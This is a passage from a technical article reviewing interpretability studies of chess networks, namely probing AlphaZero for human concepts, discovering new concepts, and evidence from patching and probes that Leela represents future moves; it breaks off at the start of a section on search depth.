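Ratings also combine different abilities, so a higher-rated network can be much weaker at tactics. The smallest network of Monroe and Chalmers is rated about 100 points above the smallest network of Ruoss and colleagues, yet it solves only 65.3% of the puzzles, compared with 85.5%. Part of the reason may be that it chooses a move in one pass, while Ruoss's network rates each move separately. A player can gain many points by making slightly better decisions in quiet positions, where there is little to calculate. Jenner likewise observes that much of Leela's strength comes from good moves in ordinary positions.

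In some positions, a good evaluation does better than a deep search. In a computer championship game, Leela reached a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break down. Monroe and Chalmers later gave the position to their largest network. In a single pass, it estimated a 76% chance of a draw and assigned 93% probability to the only move that holds the draw. Stockfish had searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the game as won for the stronger side. The network can't have found this by searching better than Stockfish, so it had most likely learned to recognize fortresses.

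The network also uses shortcuts that occasionally fail. The Leela team examined an attention head in BT4 that identifies the enemy pieces that can move to a given square. In one position, it wrongly included a knight on d4 among the pieces that could reach f6, which is two squares away diagonally. The team suggests that the head looks for pieces of the right type at any distance that some piece could cover, without checking that the type and distance match. A network could use approximate rules like this one to look ahead or to judge the position directly, and we couldn't tell which from its rating.

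Puzzles are a better test than ordinary positions because they reward calculation more. But even a hard puzzle may contain a pattern that occurred thousands of times in training. Learning more from behaviour alone would require positions in which the familiar pattern suggests the wrong move and only calculation reveals the right one. A commenter on Arjun's post had started to collect such positions. The commenter had once trained a transformer to predict tournament moves, and remembered that it was strong in the opening and its moves always looked sensible, but it couldn't look ahead.

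## What does concept probing in AlphaZero show?

A probe can show what a network represents about a position, which a rating can't. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used probes to test whether AlphaZero's network had developed concepts that human players use, such as material, king safety and threats. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, so it can't have copied these concepts from human games.

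AlphaZero's network is convolutional, unlike the transformer in which Jenner and colleagues report look-ahead. It has 20 blocks, and each block adds the result of two convolutions to the activations it receives. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without MCTS. They trained it for 1 million steps and saved copies, called checkpoints, along the way. By training a separate probe for every block and checkpoint, they could see how deep in the network a concept appeared and how early in training.

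### How the probes work

In this study, a concept is any rule that assigns a number to a position. The rule for "bishop pair", for example, gives 1 if the player to move has bishops on both colours of square, and 0 otherwise. Many of the concepts are terms from the evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish 8. This function rates a position as it stands, and a separate search looks ahead. The researchers programmed another 116 concepts. A program can compute every concept, so nobody had to label positions by hand.

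For each concept $c$, the researchers looked for the probe weights $w$ that minimise

$$L\big(g_w(z^d),\, c(z^0)\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Here $z^0$ is the input position, $z^d$ is the list of activations after block $d$, and $L$ is the squared error of the probe's prediction. For concepts with many possible values, the probe is linear, with $g_w(z^d) = w^{\top}[z^d, 1]$. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers pass the same sum through a function that maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe relies on only a small part of the activations. Training the probe does not change the network.

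The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games. They trained most probes on about 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 others. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0. For other concepts, they reported $r^2$, the share of the concept's variation that the probe accounts for.

To check that a high score reflects something the network learned, McGrath and colleagues made the usual comparison with probes on the raw input and added two further baselines:

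- **A network with random weights.** An untrained network already mixes the input into thousands of new numbers, and a linear probe can sometimes find a concept in that mixture. Only a gain over this baseline comes from training.
- **Random labels.** This is a simple control task, a test in which the probe has to predict something meaningless. If a probe succeeds at that, it is powerful enough to learn the answers by itself.

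The scores for random labels were zero everywhere, which was almost inevitable because the researchers scored the probes on new positions, and no probe can predict a random label it has never seen. Control tasks are more informative when the labels follow an arbitrary but fixed rule. In language, for example, researchers can give each word a random label and keep it the same in every sentence, so a powerful probe could learn the assignment. The comparisons with the raw input and the untrained network are more useful than the random-label test.

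### Where and when the concepts appear

For many concepts, probe scores are low on the raw input and in the untrained network, and often stay low in every block until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rise quickly with depth and level off, usually by the tenth of the 20 blocks. The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports an $r^2$ above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score.

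This leaves the second half of the network largely unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks select a move or compute features outside the set of concepts they tested. Some concepts become harder to read as AlphaZero improves. After 100,000 training steps, probes on the later blocks predict Stockfish's material score less well than before. The researchers also split the activations into recurring components without using labels, but could not explain most of those in the later layers.

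*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) found a similar decline in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. Probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. If these networks do search, they may well do so in later layers, where probes for human concepts are least accurate.

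To relate the concepts to the network's judgement, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's value output $v$ from the concepts alone:

$$\hat v = \tanh\big(w^{\top}[c_1, \dots, c_N, 1]\big)$$

A large weight means the concept helps predict how AlphaZero rates the position. Material and space have weights distinguishable from zero after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility follow after 8,000 steps, but their weights become substantial only from about 32,000. In a separate version that uses only piece counts, the weights approach textbook piece values by about 128,000 steps.

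Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, described a similar order after watching the checkpoints play each other, before he had seen the other results. The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 games, which Kramnik attributed to a better grasp of material. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss, and he thought the main improvement was in its understanding of king safety. He found the 128,000-step version much better at judging which attacks would succeed. Better look-ahead could produce that improvement, but so could better heuristics about exposed kings.

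### AlphaZero's openings and human history

AlphaZero's first moves became less varied during training, while human first moves became more varied over the centuries. Entropy measures this variety and is higher when more moves are about equally likely. AlphaZero's policy started at 4.32 bits, the figure for 20 equally likely moves, and fell to an average of 2.86 bits. Human games rose from 0.33 bits between 1400 and 1800, when almost everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares, to 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is uneven because the human records come mostly from fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

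AlphaZero adopted most of its basic openings between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, around the time that many concepts became readable. Its final preferences depended partly on chance. In the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies on the third turn, and many players consider them equally good. In two of four training runs, the policy gave one reply probabilities of 93% and 89%. In the other two, it gave the other reply 89% and 86%. Look-ahead is unlikely to explain such strong preferences between two nearly equal moves. They look more like habits that formed early in training and that self-play then reinforced.

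### Which concepts involve a future move?

Most of the concepts describe the current position. A few refer to moves a player could make next, and these matter most for the question of look-ahead.

| Concept | Question | Does it involve a future move? |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Whose pieces are worth more? | No |
| Bishop pair | Does the player have bishops on both colours? | No |
| Check | Is an enemy piece attacking the player's king? | No |
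| Pinned pawn | Is a pawn shielding its king from an attack? | No, though the definition refers to what moving it would expose |
| Mobility | How freely can each side's pieces move? | It takes account of possible moves, but not of where they lead |
| Queen capture | Can the player take the enemy queen? | Yes, one move |
| Mate threat | Could the opponent give checkmate in one move? | Yes, one move by the opponent, after which there must be no escape |

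The probe's accuracy for mate threats keeps rising throughout the network instead of levelling off halfway. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers process threats further and that the network represents some direct consequences of the opponent's possible moves. They write that "some one-step planning is arguably encoded", a claim the preprint makes more firmly.

The more cautious wording is right. A hand-written program could detect a mate threat by skipping the player's turn, trying every move for the opponent and checking whether the king can escape. But whether a threat exists is a fixed property of the current position, and a network can approximate it by recognising patterns, such as a king shut in behind its own pawns while an enemy rook has a clear path to the back rank.

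The rise with depth doesn't establish that the network looks ahead either. With two convolutions per block, information needs at least four blocks to cross the board. Any concept that combines distant pieces therefore takes several blocks to compute, whether or not the network looks ahead. More depth also lets a network combine simple patterns into more complex ones.

A probe could also score well by detecting general danger to the king instead of the mate threat itself. The test positions come from human games, where a mate threat usually comes with an exposed king and enemy pieces nearby. Testing the probe on pairs of nearly identical positions, where the mate works in only one, could rule this out.

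McGrath and colleagues found a second sign of look-ahead in the errors of the probe that best predicted Stockfish's total score. They examined the largest 0.05% of its errors, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did. All 12 came from the middle of an exchange, and White could capture Black's queen in each.

Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for such a capture, because Stockfish searches through exchanges before applying it. AlphaZero's search has no such rule and may stop halfway through an exchange, so the network has to give a sensible value to the unfinished position. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network must encode "some minimal form of look ahead".

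This evidence is interesting because information about the capture showed up even though the researchers trained the probe to reproduce a score that ignores it. But a heuristic could also explain the result. If the network had learned that attacking the queen is good when it is your turn, the probe would err in the same direction, even if the network did not represent the board after the capture. The researchers also probed directly for the concept of being able to take the queen. At most, these 12 positions show look-ahead by a single move, with no sign that the network compares continuations.

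### A readable concept need not be used

Stockfish's "imbalance" term seems to be present in AlphaZero's network without affecting its evaluation of positions. Probes can read it from the early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs. It has almost no weight in predicting the value output, apart from a small, brief rise around 32,000 training steps. The early layers apparently produce this information while computing something else, and the network then drops it.

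A concept can have a large weight even if the network doesn't use it to reach its judgement. The weights describe correlations, and chess concepts overlap. The side with more material usually has more mobility too, so one concept can get a large weight because it correlates with the other. The input and random-network baselines can't correct for this. They show that training made a concept easier to read, but the network may have learned a related concept of its own, and later layers may not use either.

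McGrath and colleagues showed that AlphaZero's network developed internal representations from which a simple probe can recover many human concepts. They chose not to run causal tests, such as the steering with chess concepts that Sandmann and colleagues later tried on Leela, so we can't tell from their results which of these concepts the network relies on to choose a move.

### Concepts taken from better and worse lines

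The human concepts explained little of the later layers, so several of the same researchers looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and humans lack. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge and represents it as a direction in the network's activations. The researchers wanted concepts that motivate a plan, so they took their examples from sequences of moves.

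They ran MCTS on a position and took the line that it preferred. Then they took other lines from the same search with clearly worse values or fewer visits. They ran the network on the positions along these lines and looked for a vector $v$ that separates the good line from the bad ones:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\ j \le \tilde T$$

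Here $z_t^{+}$ is the list of activations for the position at step $t$ of the good line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ is the corresponding list for a worse line that branches off at step $j$. The inequality requires the concept to be more strongly present in the good line at every step. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. Minimising the sum of the absolute weights keeps the vector sparse, which they hope will isolate a single idea. As printed, a vector of zeros would meet every condition, so the actual procedure must exclude it somehow. The optimisation problem is convex, so standard methods can find the best solution rather than a merely local one.

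Schut and colleagues chose starting positions from AlphaZero's games where two late versions of the network, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They concentrated on the last layer before the outputs and on a layer in the policy part. In both, the activations varied in more independent directions for AlphaZero's games than for grandmasters' games: 8,269 against 7,857 in the last layer, and 6,771 against 6,544 in the policy layer. They take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain ideas that human games don't.

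Most of the vectors found in AlphaZero were not useful, because they represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Two filters removed these vectors.

**Teachability.** For each concept, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions that met the same inequalities. They chose as the student the latest checkpoint that picked the final network's move in less than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to copy the final network's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. In the examples they report, a student improved more after training on prototypes than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played them as well as a checkpoint with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

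To test for novelty, the researchers then tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in human games. They kept a vector only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was always more accurate. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

Training on prototypes also improved the students on random positions, and by more than training on random positions did. This complicates the teachability result, because the prototypes may be richer examples of good chess in addition to whatever idea they have in common.

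### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the surviving concepts. The blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the participants as the grandmasters Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first attempted four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero's search had found, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

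| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The published table lists 7 of 15 for the last entry, but the stated gain of 6 percentage points fits a total of 16. Together, the grandmasters went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

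In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated it to e3. The detour matters because White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Black's pawn on h6 makes the black king vulnerable, so White stands better after the sacrifice, whereas White is lost if the pawn isn't there. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two afterward.

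The evidence that the grandmasters learned particular concepts is weak. No comparison group studied unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games, so the participants may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. The puzzles in the two tests may also have differed in difficulty, although the researchers assigned them at random.

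The average gain is also less certain than it looks. Schut and colleagues report a gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with changes only in whole puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.3. They describe the study as a proof of concept, and the results don't support a stronger claim.

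### Plans from the search program

The plans in this experiment came from Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). In the bishop puzzle, MCTS simulated the ten further moves that justify the first one. The method for finding concepts also depends on MCTS, which supplies the positions along each line. The network then processes each position in a separate forward pass, so the concept vectors describe what it represents about a later position once that position is its input. They don't show whether the network represents anything about a later position while its input is still the first one.

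The teachability test bears more directly on the question, because the student's policy picks a move in one forward pass. After a few examples, the student could find the final network's move in new positions of the same kind. But it might have learned which features of a position make the plan a good one, much as a human player learns that a certain pawn structure favours a certain attack. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that amplifying a concept vector shifts AlphaZero's moves towards that concept. This is evidence that the network uses the concept, which the earlier probing study did not provide. But the effect could come from either look-ahead or recognising such features.

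*Chessformer* adds detail from a later network, reporting features for forks and pins that researchers can trace to individual squares. Such features are equally useful for look-ahead and for heuristics.

A direct test of look-ahead would try to predict a specific later move using only the activations for the current position. *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises the concern that probing with hand-coded concepts would be hard to extend to less clear-cut domains. This isn't a problem for future moves in chess, since an engine can supply them. Jenner and colleagues trained probes to predict future moves from Leela's activations.

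## What is the evidence that Leela looks ahead?

To test whether Leela uses future moves to choose its current one, Jenner and colleagues overwrote activations on single squares, cut connections between squares, and trained probes to predict a later move. They focused on the squares involved in the later move because they guessed that Leela stores the move there. In the knight puzzle, the most important of these squares is h4, where White's rook gives checkmate after Black takes the knight on g6.

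### From 64 squares to a move

Leela receives the position as 12 grids, one for each type of piece on each side, plus a few details such as castling rights. The board always faces the player to move, so the network doesn't have to learn everything separately for each colour. Each square also comes with a fixed list of the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move.

The network keeps 768 activations for each square and has 360 attention heads across its 15 layers. Every square can take in information from every other square, whereas a token in most language models can only take in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward parts are about a third of the usual size, so attention does an unusually large share of the computation.

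Like the later Chessformer, this network scores a move from the final activations of the move's starting and ending squares, so the score of knight to g6 depends only on the activations at the knight's current square and at g6. Anything the network computes about a rook on h4 can affect that score only if it reaches one of these two squares before the last layer.

This network's developers trained it to reproduce the results of an earlier network's MCTS searches, rather than training it on its own games. The two objectives are very similar.

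Leela normally receives earlier positions from the game as well as the current one, so the researchers would have had to invent a history for every board they edited. Changing the history usually made little difference to Leela's output, but it sometimes made a large one, for reasons they could not identify. They therefore trained their copy further until it behaved the same with and without a history. This copy plays as well as the original, and the attention heads they had already examined seemed to work as before, although they checked this only informally.

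### Choosing puzzles that call for calculation

Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known principal variation of at least three moves. Their early results on tactical puzzles were noisy and often weak. In their post, Jenner suspects that many of the puzzles were easy enough to solve by pattern matching.

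To remove the easy ones, they used a much weaker Leela network, a convolutional one with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- The weak network gives none of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability above 10%.
- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%.

Both networks evaluate each move from the position just before it. In the knight puzzle, the weak network must therefore miss both the knight move in the starting position and the rook move after the capture. About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set. In this smaller set, effects that the researchers had previously seen in some of the puzzles appeared more reliably.

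Because of the other two conditions, the researchers know which future move to look for. If Leela got a puzzle wrong, it might still be looking ahead, but along any of many wrong lines. And if Black had two good replies to the knight move, White's next move would depend on Black's choice. Jenner and colleagues set the thresholds after looking at a few puzzles by hand, and did not adjust them to improve their results.

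The filter also changes the mix of puzzles. The first two moves end on the same square in 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% before filtering. In the example, the knight goes to g6 and the pawn takes it there. This pattern is usually due to a sacrifice, which a weak network tends to overlook. The effects that Jenner and colleagues report are generally much stronger in these puzzles than in the others, so their averages mainly describe sacrifices. Jenner's impression is that the mechanisms are "much less prevalent in random states" than in the puzzles.

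The filter can't guarantee that the remaining puzzles require look-ahead. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters as the weak network, so it could have learned many heuristics that the weak network is too small to learn.

### Choosing a small change to the board

The second board for activation patching had to be close to the original. With a random position from the dataset, nearly all activations would differ and many parts of the network would seem important. The researchers used the weak network again to choose a small change automatically:

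1. They generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square, and discarded illegal positions.
2. They kept a candidate only if Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10%.
3. They discarded it if the weak network's log odds for that move fell by more than 0.2. Such changes often spoil the move for an obvious reason, such as a new enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece lands.
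4. They discarded it if Leela's value output showed a clear improvement for the player. These changes often create a new and much better move, such as the capture of a queen.
5. From the rest, they chose the candidate that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

In the knight puzzle, this procedure picked a change that puts a piece on h6. When Black's pawn leaves h7 to take the knight, it opens the file between a rook on h4 and the black king on h8. The piece on h6 blocks that file, so the rook no longer gives mate and White has lost a knight for nothing. The weak network's output hardly changes, because it didn't give the sacrifice a high probability before the change.

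### Overwriting the rook's square

The researchers patched every square at every layer, one at a time, numbering the layers from 0 to 14.

In the knight puzzle, the most important square in the early layers must be h6, because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers it is g6, as expected, since the score of the knight move depends directly on that square. In between, it is h4, even though h4 is the same on both boards and the score of the knight move doesn't depend on h4's final activations.

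The same pattern holds on average across the dataset. Overwriting the target square of the 3rd move in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88. For a move that starts at a probability of 50%, where the log odds are 0, this gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0 - 1.88, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.88}} \approx 0.13$$

so the probability falls from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the strongest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the changed square and the targets of the 1st and 3rd moves. The average of these maxima in layer 10 is 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 37%. This is a demanding comparison, because it picks out the most important other square in every puzzle after the fact, whereas the hypothesis named the 3rd move's target in advance.

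For Leela to respond to the change on h6, information about it has to reach g6 or the knight's square. Much of that information passes through the square where the rook would land, as one would expect if the network represents the rook's move. A simple heuristic, such as "this sacrifice fails if something stands on h6", could send it straight from h6 to g6 without going through that square.

But patching doesn't show what the activations on h4 represent. They might mean "the rook gives mate here" or only "a rook could use this square". A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues objected that a network that merely recognised the mating pattern would also need information about whether h4 is available to the rook.

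The effect also varies widely between puzzles, which the average doesn't show. Jenner told Filan in *38.3*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk, that some puzzles show no effect, even after the filtering. In others, small interventions lower the probability of the best move from 50% or 60% to 10% or less. Jenner could explain many of the failures after looking at them by hand, but conceded that this need not convince readers.

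### The missing reply

White's rook can give mate only because Black's pawn has left the h-file. A network that worked through this line would therefore need to represent Black's capture in some way, but patching experiments show no special role for the squares of the second move.

In the knight puzzle, the test can't detect whether the 2nd move's target square plays a role, because the pawn and the knight land on the same square. In the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves end on different squares, the 2nd move's target doesn't stand out from the other squares. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that the opponent's reply is usually obvious, because the puzzles were filtered for this. The other is that losing information about the opponent's best reply should not lower the network's rating of the 1st move.

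The method may also be responsible. Patching detects only information that differs between the two boards. If Black's best reply to the knight move is the same with or without a piece on h6, the activations that represent the reply may be the same too, in which case swapping them changes nothing.

The network seems to represent the opponent's reply. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that probes can recover the opponent's moves, even though patching them has no clear effect. Jenner also mentions an attention head that seems to follow the opponent's likely moves, but the team did not investigate it closely enough to include it in the paper. No experiment has yet shown that Leela uses the reply to choose its move, which leaves a gap in the case for look-ahead.

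### One connection in head L12H12

If h4 holds information that the network needs on g6, some part of the network must carry it there. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn and found that one had a much larger average effect than any other. They call it L12H12, for head 12 in layer 12.

The attention weight in L12H12 from the target square of the 3rd move to the target square of the 1st is often large, and in 29.8% of the puzzles it is the largest of the head's 4,096 (64 × 64) weights. In the knight puzzle, this weight connects h4 to g6. The researchers describe the connection as moving information "backward in time" because it carries information about a later move to the square of an earlier one.

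They then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. Setting all 4,095 of the head's other weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million such weights for every position, so it is remarkable that one can matter this much. The result also fits the patching experiment, in which the important square is the rook's in layers 10 and 11 and the knight's after layer 12.

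This evidence is more specific than the evidence from patching squares, because it identifies a path the information takes. However, the path is important only in a minority of puzzles. In most puzzles, cutting it lowers the log odds by less than 1.5, so the network must either have other routes or not need the information.

The effect also depends on the type of puzzle. When the first two moves end on different squares, cutting the single connection has less effect than cutting the other 4,095, so the head may do something else in those puzzles. Cruz later sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square and found that L12H12 matters most when the first two do, especially if the line ends in checkmate. When the second move lands elsewhere, patching any single head has little effect. The knight puzzle is therefore close to the ideal case for this head, and most of the evidence for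 a "backward" connection comes from similar puzzles.

### Piece-movement heads

Looking ahead to the rook's move is useful only if the network also computes what a rook on h4 would do. Jenner and colleagues looked for this computation in attention heads whose weights follow the moves of a particular piece. In a "knight head", for example, each square draws information mainly from squares a knight's move away. By inspecting random examples, they found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the layers.

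The analysis of attention heads leaves out kings, pawns and queens. Few puzzles in the dataset begin with a king move, and different heads seem to handle a pawn's ordinary moves and its captures. Very few heads track queen moves, probably because the network combines rook and bishop heads instead.

The experiment cut the connections leading out of the 3rd move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes this move. In the knight puzzle, that would mean cutting every connection out of h4 in the 29 rook heads except the one to d4, where the rook now stands. Keeping that connection would let the network still represent the move itself, but the network would lose the means to work out that the rook gives mate from h4.

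The knight puzzle only illustrates the idea. The researchers measured the effect on puzzles whose principal variation goes beyond the 3rd move, so that there would be further consequences to work out. In 60% of these, the cut lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5. Cutting the same square's connections in the heads for other pieces, or cutting connections out of a random square, had little effect.

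This effect is far more common than the one from L12H12. Comparing pieces shows that the important connections of h4 are those of the piece that hasn't moved there yet. If h4 were important only as a square near the king, it should matter little whether the researchers cut its rook connections or its bishop connections.

A heuristic could still account for part of this. A rule that detects weaknesses to a rook on the h-file would also have to combine information along the lines rooks move along. Jenner and colleagues accept that these heads probably have many simpler uses unrelated to look-ahead. They also expect many heads involved in look-ahead not to specialise in one type of piece.

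### Reading the rook's move with a probe

The remaining experiment asks whether the activations reveal which move comes 3rd. Jenner and colleagues modelled their probe on L12H12, which computes its weights by comparing the activations of two squares. The probe receives the target square $t_1$ of the 1st move, which is available from Leela's own output, and gives every square $y$ a probability of being the target $t_3$ of the 3rd:

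$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left((h_y^{L})^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1}^{L} + c\right)$$

Here $h_y^{L}$ is the list of 768 activations for square $y$ after layer $L$. The learned matrices $U$ and $V$ shorten the lists of the two squares to 32 numbers each, and the probe multiplies these together to get a score. The softmax function turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The learned constant $c$ doesn't affect the probabilities, since it adds the same amount to every score. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in the activations of each square separately.

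In the knight puzzle, the probe learns that the 1st move ends on g6 and has to pick out h4. A second probe of the same form, with its own weights, then uses h4 to find the square from which the rook comes:

$$\Pr(s_3 = y \mid t_3) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left((h_y^{L})^{\top} U'^{\top} V' h_{t_3}^{L} + c'\right)$$

The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rises with depth and peaks after layer 12, where the probe predicts the correct target square in 92% of puzzles. The abstract describes this as predicting the move, but the figure is for the target square. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on activations from a copy of Leela with random weights. Guessing among 64 squares would give less than 2%, so the position alone provides some information, but Leela's training accounts for most of the accuracy.

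Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments with the original team's code and reached 90% on 23,601 puzzles chosen by the same criteria. The figure was up to 79% for puzzles that an intermediate layer solves but the final output gets wrong. Leela therefore also contains information about the 3rd move on some puzzles it fails to solve.

The probe is the most direct evidence that Leela represents a future move, because the probe has to identify that move. But as with AlphaZero's concepts, the network may not use the information that a probe can read from it. The network may not even predict the move itself. A trained network has many features that a random one lacks, such as which squares let a rook give check, and the probe might combine these into a good prediction. Jenner told Filan that the probe result would be very suggestive on its own, but hard to interpret.

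When the team removed the probe's learned direction from Leela's activations, Leela often played worse, but other changes to the activations did about as much damage. The team has no result in which adding a vector from the probe makes Leela choose a different move. Bush and colleagues did redirect their Sokoban agent in this way. The case for Leela is weaker in this respect because the researchers can disrupt its use of a future move but haven't made it plan for a different one.

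The experiments make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The probe predicts a future move but doesn't show that Leela uses it. The interventions show that Leela depends on information stored on that move's target square, but they don't show what that information is. An explanation without look-ahead would have to account for both results, and for the special role of the heads that match the piece making the 3rd move. Together, the results make it likely that Leela represents the 3rd move in many of these puzzles and uses it to choose the 1st, although they don't exclude heuristics built around the same squares.

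### What changed in the published version

Jenner and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in June 2024 and published a revised version at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, later that year. The experiments on the policy output and their main results are the same in both. They called their findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the preprint and "clear evidence" in the conference version. The new wording is more accurate, because a proof would have to exclude every other explanation.

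The conference version also extends the claim from the policy network to the value network. The researchers repeated the interventions and measured the change in the log odds of winning according to the value output. The results were similar overall. L12H12 mattered about as much as before, with an average reduction of 0.49, but a head in the last layer, L14H3, was also very important. These results add only a little to the evidence, because the policy and value outputs share all 15 layers and we would expect an intervention in those layers to affect both.

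### Limits of the evidence

The most basic of the four limitations Jenner and colleagues list is that they can't say how the look-ahead works. They know of one head that carries information back from the 3rd move and several dozen that seem to help with its consequences, but they don't know how the network finds the rook move. Jenner described two possibilities to Filan. The network might start from an attractive checkmate and look for a move that prepares it, or it might start from possible first moves and work out a good continuation for each. The experiments don't distinguish between these. Nobody has an account of Leela as detailed as the one Brinkmann and colleagues gave of their tree-climbing transformer.

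The puzzles are also unusually tactical, so the results show little about how Leela combines look-ahead with heuristics in ordinary play. Jenner guesses that Leela always does some look-ahead, but that heuristics are often enough to determine the move. In those positions, cutting the connections would not change the move.

Chess may also favour look-ahead unusually strongly, because its rules are simple and exact and a single future move can decide whether the present one wins or loses. The researchers say they can't draw immediate conclusions about language models from their results.

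Finally, they looked for only one line of play in each puzzle. In the example, they tested whether Leela represents the knight sacrifice and the rook mate, but not whether it compares this line with a knight retreat. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, based on a few positions, but the team never tested this systematically. Leela could also look ahead without search, by examining a single promising line and falling back on a move that looks safe if that line fails.

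## How many moves ahead does Leela look, and does it compare lines?

In the knight puzzle, a network that looks ahead along a single line would work through the sacrifice and the rook mate. If a piece on h6 spoiled the mate, the network would retreat the knight without working out where the retreat leads. A network that searches would work through both the sacrifice and the retreat, and would choose the sacrifice because that line ends better.

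A network that compares lines and one that follows only one line often play the same move, but they respond differently when their representations of later moves are erased. Suppose a position has two good first moves. If the network compares lines, erasing what it represents about the later moves of one line should make it favour the other. If it follows only one line, erasing the later moves of the other should change nothing.

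Jenner and colleagues could not run this test on their main dataset, because it included only puzzles with a single winning line. They tried something similar on a few positions they set up themselves, each with two first moves leading to much the same checkmate. Jenner told Filan that Leela's estimate of winning stayed high when they intervened on one move and collapsed when they intervened on both. Jenner compares this to a logical "or" or a maximum. A tree search also takes a maximum on the player's own turn, since a position is as good as its best move. But a heuristic that reacts to any available mating pattern would behave the same way. The team never developed the test into a full experiment.

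### Sorting puzzles by their squares

Cruz studied how far ahead Leela looks and whether it considers alternative lines, using the same network as Jenner and colleagues. Because Leela treats sacrifices differently from other tactics, Cruz first sorted the puzzles by the squares on which the moves end. The square where the first move ends gets the number 1, and each new square gets the next number.

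The knight puzzle belongs to type 112 because the knight lands on g6, the pawn captures it there, and the rook lands on h4. In type 123, all three moves end on different squares. Longer puzzles get longer labels, such as 11223, where the opponent captures on the square of the player's 1st move, then on the square of the 3rd, and the player's 5th move goes to a new square.

Cruz used the original dataset of about 22,000 puzzles for lines of three and five moves, and collected another 2,200 puzzles with lines of exactly seven moves. The 7th move is the player's fourth turn, six moves after the one Leela has to choose. Long puzzles are rare, so Cruz relaxed the filters. The weak network could give the correct first move a probability of up to 20% instead of 5%, and the opponent's first reply no longer had to be obvious to it. Leela had to favour the correct 1st, 2nd and 3rd moves but didn't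 have to favour the correct later ones, so in some of these puzzles it may favour a different 7th move from the one the probe has to predict.

### How deep the evidence goes

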